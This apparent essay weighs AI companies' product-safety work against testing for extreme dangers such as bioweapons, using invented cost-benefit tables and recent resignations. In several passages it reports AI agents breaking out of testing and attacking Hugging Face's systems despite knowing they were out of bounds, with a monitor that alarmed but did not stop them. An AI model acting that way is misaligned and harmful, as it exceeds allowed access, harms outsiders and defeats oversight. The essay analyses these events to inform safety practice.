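A company can get better at preventing failures and still become more dangerous. Suppose a company has four serious failures with one generation of models, each causing $1 million in damage. It learns from them and halves the number of failures with each new generation, but each failure does ten times as much damage as before. Total damage rises from $4 million to $20 million and then to $100 million, even though the company could truthfully report fewer incidents each time.

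Robinson's main example is OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from going rogue during testing. The company tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in, but its defences soon failed again. According to 华尔街见闻, the monitoring system raised an alarm the second time but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI's current rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

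Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had already named nuclear power and aerospace as models for its own layers of protection, but Robinson says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He also wants scientists to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching before anyone builds much stronger ones. He expects the pressure for such changes to come from outside the companies.

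OpenAI told Bloomberg that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it is making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The first three steps should make failures rarer or smaller, but they don't address Robinson's point that learning by trial and error requires failures. The last would, if OpenAI could reliably tell in advance what it can manage. There is reason to doubt this because OpenAI underestimated the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, though its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, made the same week Robinson's essay appeared, gives some confidence.

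His comparison with nuclear power has limits too. Many aviation and nuclear safety rules came from investigations of past accidents, so those industries also learned from failure. Engineers understand how a reactor can fail far better than anyone understands a large language model. And some problems, such as emotional dependence, may appear only after months of use. Trial and error therefore suits harms that a company can notice and reverse quickly, but not weapons skills.

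Robinson's main examples also come from testing before release. They are strong evidence against a hurried research culture, but weaker evidence against releasing ordinary products in stages. He blames a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". A slower schedule would give more time both to the staff studying dependence and to those testing for weapons skills, so his argument does not favour moving people from one track to the other.

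## The case for putting extreme dangers first

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had reached a much larger audience less than four weeks before Robinson announced that he was leaving OpenAI. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, wrote on X that neither was acting responsibly and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and it would be self-improving if it could build its own successors. The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

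### Coxon's complaint and the replies

Coxon had trained models, not tested their safety. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the staff were under, and that private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to build such systems. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he didn't call the safety work fake. After four months at Anthropic, he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an Axios interview.

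Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers largely agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. According to City AM, he also said the risk from current models was low. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, blamed commercial incentives and developers' belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

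Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon thinks a company shouldn't join a race even if it is inevitable. He blames Anthropic for starting the latest race towards self-improving AI, and says this pushed OpenAI to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) relays both positions from Business Insider.

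This dispute is only partly about how to divide safety staff. Coxon wanted slower development, and Hubinger's estimate concerns future systems that alignment researchers are trying to learn to control. Their warnings support dangerous-capability evaluations mainly if companies use the results to decide when to slow down. The more direct arguments for these evaluations are older and concern weapons.

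### One attacker is enough

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued from the scale of the possible harm. Someone who could make a contagious weapon today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill large numbers of strangers lack the skill and discipline. A model that patiently guided an average person through the work step by step would give the ability to people who already have the motive. Amodei thinks deaths could run into the millions, and that one attacker would be enough even if the motive is extremely rare.

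He also raises an objection that he thinks sceptics have neglected, which is that the people a model could help may not want to use it. A biological attack might take months, infect the attacker and kill people the attacker didn't mean to harm. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he considers this "very flimsy protection", since some terrorists have spent years preparing attacks.

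A pathogen also spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a new pathogen could kill millions, with "few available societal safeguards". Nobody can withdraw an outbreak the way OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI therefore accepts that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. As Robinson objected, learning by trial and error would require some of those harms to happen first.

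The argument is weaker for other dangers. OpenAI gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because a biological attack could be much worse. Amodei thinks that cyberattacks are far less likely to kill people and that defenders have at least some hope of keeping up.

### Defences that take years

A company can add a filter to its own model quickly, but other defences take much longer. Amodei wants better early detection of outbreaks, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and faster vaccine development. He also wants the government to require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers' orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. If an evaluator found that the next model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a warning a year before launch would be much more useful than one a few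 weeks before, because these defences couldn't be put in place in weeks.

Laws also take time. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about hacking. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same abilities. The Preparedness Framework also treats its High threshold for AI that improves AI as a deadline. By the time a model reaches that threshold, the company should have made significant progress on the security and safety research needed at the Critical level.

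But a company can also start too early. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the lead-time argument is much stronger now than when OpenAI's Preparedness team had four members.

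### Who pays for prevention

Anthropic's weapons classifiers accounted for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models, Amodei wrote in January, although the newer design should cost much less. Most customers gain nothing from this spending, while the benefit goes largely to people who have never used Claude. The classifiers also occasionally block customers' harmless questions. A company that removes its filters saves money but imposes extra risk on everyone, which economists call a negative externality. Each company therefore has a reason to remove its filters, even if doing so would leave them all worse off. Amodei doubts that any one company can solve this voluntarily, and he doesn't think liability is enough either.

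People harmed by a chatbot are usually customers, who can complain, leave or sue. That gives the company some reason to prevent harm, but not always enough. Users returned more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o, so in the short run the less safe product was better for business. The commercial argument therefore shows only that companies have a stronger business incentive to work on current harms than on extreme dangers.

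Preventing catastrophes can also bring some reward. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

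### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can afford only one of two programmes. Its chatbot causes 1,000 grave injuries or deaths a year, and the first programme, for product safety, would prevent 300 of them. The second would make an event that would kill 10 million people 10 percent less likely.

The expected number of deaths that the second programme prevents is the yearly chance of the event, times the share of that chance that the programme removes, times 10 million:

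| Yearly chance of the event | Expected deaths prevented if the programme cuts the chance by a tenth | If it cuts the chance by a hundredth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.03% | 300 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

If the programme on extreme dangers cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, the two programmes do equal good when that chance starts at 0.03 percent. At 0.01 percent, the product safety programme does three times as much good as the other, and at 0.1 percent the programme on extreme dangers does more than three times as much. If the cut is a hundredth, the break-even point rises to 0.3 percent. The comparison counts an injury as equal to a death, which favours product safety.

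The ranking therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much one more evaluator would lower that chance. Nobody has measured either well. People argue constantly about the likelihood but pay much less attention to the evaluator's effect, which matters just as much.

### A test has to change a decision

Testing for a dangerous capability lowers the risk only if someone does something different because of the result, such as delaying a release, adding a filter or repairing software.

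Suppose that when a new model is dangerous, one more team of evaluators has a 25 percent chance of finding something that the existing staff would miss. Suppose also that the company acts on such findings 80 percent of the time, and that acting removes half the risk. The team would then lower the risk by a tenth (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1). If the company acted only 8 percent of the time, the same team would lower it by a hundredth. If attackers could switch to a rival's model, acting would remove much less than half the risk.

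OpenAI found that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and responded with stricter security and limits on who could use its hacking abilities, so the evaluation almost certainly reduced some risk. The same tests would have done very little for safety if a company had planned to release the model the same way regardless of the result. A wrong result can increase the risk if a weak test misses a dangerous capability and the developer becomes less careful.

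Evaluations can also help a company decide where to spend its money. Suppose managers think the yearly chance of the catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1 percent. If they choose the second programme without testing, it prevents an average of 550 deaths a year. If a perfect test showed which figure was right, they could choose product safety for the lower figure and the second programme for the higher one, and prevent an average of 650. The test would therefore prevent an average of 100 more deaths a year, but only if the managers are willing to switch.

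### Probabilities that people make up

There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate their frequency, but an analyst can try to estimate the risk by multiplying assumptions. If one in 100 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users tried to start a pandemic in a given year, 10 percent of those got past the safeguards, and 1 percent of those who got past them succeeded, the chance of a pandemic would be about 0.9 percent a year. If only one user in a billion tried, the same share got past the safeguards, and only 0.01 percent of those succeeded, the chance would be about 0.0009 percent. The first estimate is a thousand times the second, and the break-even point lies between them.

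Breaking the estimate into parts at least shows which ones researchers can improve. Red-teamers can test how often people get past the safeguards, and laboratory trials can give some idea of how often those people would then succeed, but how many people would try is mostly guesswork.

Estimates of human extinction are even less reliable. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified a loss of human control. The survey questions didn't have Hubinger's ten-year limit. The survey shows that researchers outside Anthropic share his worry, but AI researchers have no demonstrated skill at predicting extinction.

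Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he thinks AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and biological disasters are worth debating. So someone who rejects Hubinger's number can still want a company to test for weapons skills.

### Stakes that swamp everything else

Hubinger's number also shows how enormous stakes can dominate a calculation. Spread evenly, 10 percent in a decade is slightly more than 1 percent a year, or about 84 million expected deaths a year among the 8 billion people alive. A programme that reduced the danger by one part in 100,000 would prevent more than 800 expected deaths, compared with 300 in the product safety example. On this reasoning, almost any project aimed at preventing extinction would come before almost any project that helps a suicidal teenager. Philosophers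 call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger wins every argument by promising a bigger reward.

The calculation looks precise only because it assumes that the programme helps. Nobody can tell whether hiring another researcher raises or lowers the chance of extinction, let alone whether it changes it by one part in 100,000. Some safety work creates danger, as OpenAI's hacking test did for Hugging Face. If a programme is about as likely to raise the risk slightly as to lower it, multiplying by 8 billion doesn't make it a good investment.

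A company should therefore ask for more evidence as the claimed effect gets smaller. A biosecurity team has a much stronger case if it can say what ability it will test for, what result would worry it and what decision would follow than if it can only point to the size of the world's population. The same rule would weaken the case for a vague plan to reduce loneliness.

### Are the warnings marketing?

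Coxon insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". The suspicion is understandable because both companies were preparing to sell shares. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics see talk of AI's threat to humanity as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Critics also think such talk could lead to regulation that protects the largest companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

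In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

Coxon had less to gain, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had a stake in OpenAI, but he was accusing OpenAI too. Many others have protested too. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, including a July letter from more than 1,100 employees asking for ways to pace AI development.

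This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is justified, because sincere people who work together can make the same mistake. Lambert describes a "religious energy" at the leading companies that he thinks distorts their employees' forecasts.

Coxon also gave outsiders very little to check. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon named no project to stop, produced no documents and suggested no law. She still thinks his example may make it easier for others to speak out.

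A warning can be both profitable and true, so evidence from people with no financial stake is more useful than questions about motive. Hugging Face, which was hacked in an incident involving OpenAI's models, had no reason to advertise them. METR's investigation and the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own failed test are also harder to dismiss as marketing than an essay by a chief executive. Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which should eventually let them check some of Anthropic's warnings.

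### How hypothetical are the dangers now?

As of 2026, a critic can no longer reasonably call it speculation that AI agents could break out of a test and attack a stranger's computers. Astra's working attacks on hardened software also show that the hacking skill described in OpenAI's framework exists.

These events should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of a disastrous cyberattack, but they are weaker evidence about pandemics. A model can write and run an exploit on a computer, while growing a pathogen still takes a person, materials and a laboratory. Older models also gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory trial.

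Amodei fears that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the entire internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026. He thinks this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It is too soon to judge his forecast, which runs to September 2027.

There is less evidence for the claim that AI will escape control by improving itself. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next models. Lambert accepts that it helps, but expects "lossy self-improvement", in which people, organisations and the models' own weaknesses keep slowing progress. He also sees the agents as trying very hard to do the task they were given. A reader replied that the agents often knew Hugging Face was out of bounds,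 and that this rarely stopped them. The reader's point seems stronger for safety, because an agent that will attack anyone to finish a task is dangerous whatever its intentions.

Better tests, monitoring and containment might each have prevented some of the damage at Hugging Face, which is a more practical reason to hire people for this work than an estimate of extinction risk.

### Where the next team should go

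Even someone who thinks catastrophes matter most shouldn't necessarily put every new employee on them. The first team usually takes the easiest and most valuable work, and later teams add less. Suppose the company in the invented example can now afford four teams. The first team on each track achieves what that track's programme did, with a cut of a tenth in the chance of catastrophe, and each further team on the same track achieves half as much as the one before:

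| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Best split of the four teams | Deaths or injuries prevented | All four on product safety | All four on extreme dangers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 3 product safety, 1 extreme dangers | 625 | 563 | 188 |
| 0.03% | 2 and 2 | 900 | 563 | 563 |
| 0.1% | 1 product safety, 3 extreme dangers | 2,050 | 563 | 1,875 |
| 1% | All 4 on extreme dangers | 18,750 | 563 | 18,750 |

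Splitting the teams between the two tracks is best whenever the fourth team on one track would do less good than the first team on the other. With these numbers, that holds for any yearly chance between about 0.004 and 0.24 percent. If later teams were as productive as the first, the company should put all four on the better track.

This makes the uncertainty about probabilities matter less. An even split would prevent 600 deaths or injuries if the chance is 0.01 percent and 1,950 if it is 0.1 percent, both within 5 percent of the best possible result. Putting everything into extreme dangers would be a serious mistake if the chance is 0.01 percent, and putting everything into product safety would be a worse one if it is 0.1 percent.

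For some work, by contrast, a small team achieves almost nothing. One virologist can't run an uplift trial alone, and a review team that reads urgent messages three days late does almost no good. So each track needs a minimum staff that managers can't reassign whenever the other has an emergency. For product safety, that would mean enough people to test each release for known harms and to read the most urgent flags in time to help. For extreme dangers, it would mean enough people to test every model that is much stronger than its predecessors before employees use it widely, and to contain it during the tests.

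Once it meets those minimums, a company could put most of its new effort into extreme dangers without neglecting its users. The case for this is strongest when its models are gaining dangerous abilities faster than its staff can test them, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and weakest when no one has yet built an easy fix, such as a break reminder, for a known harm.
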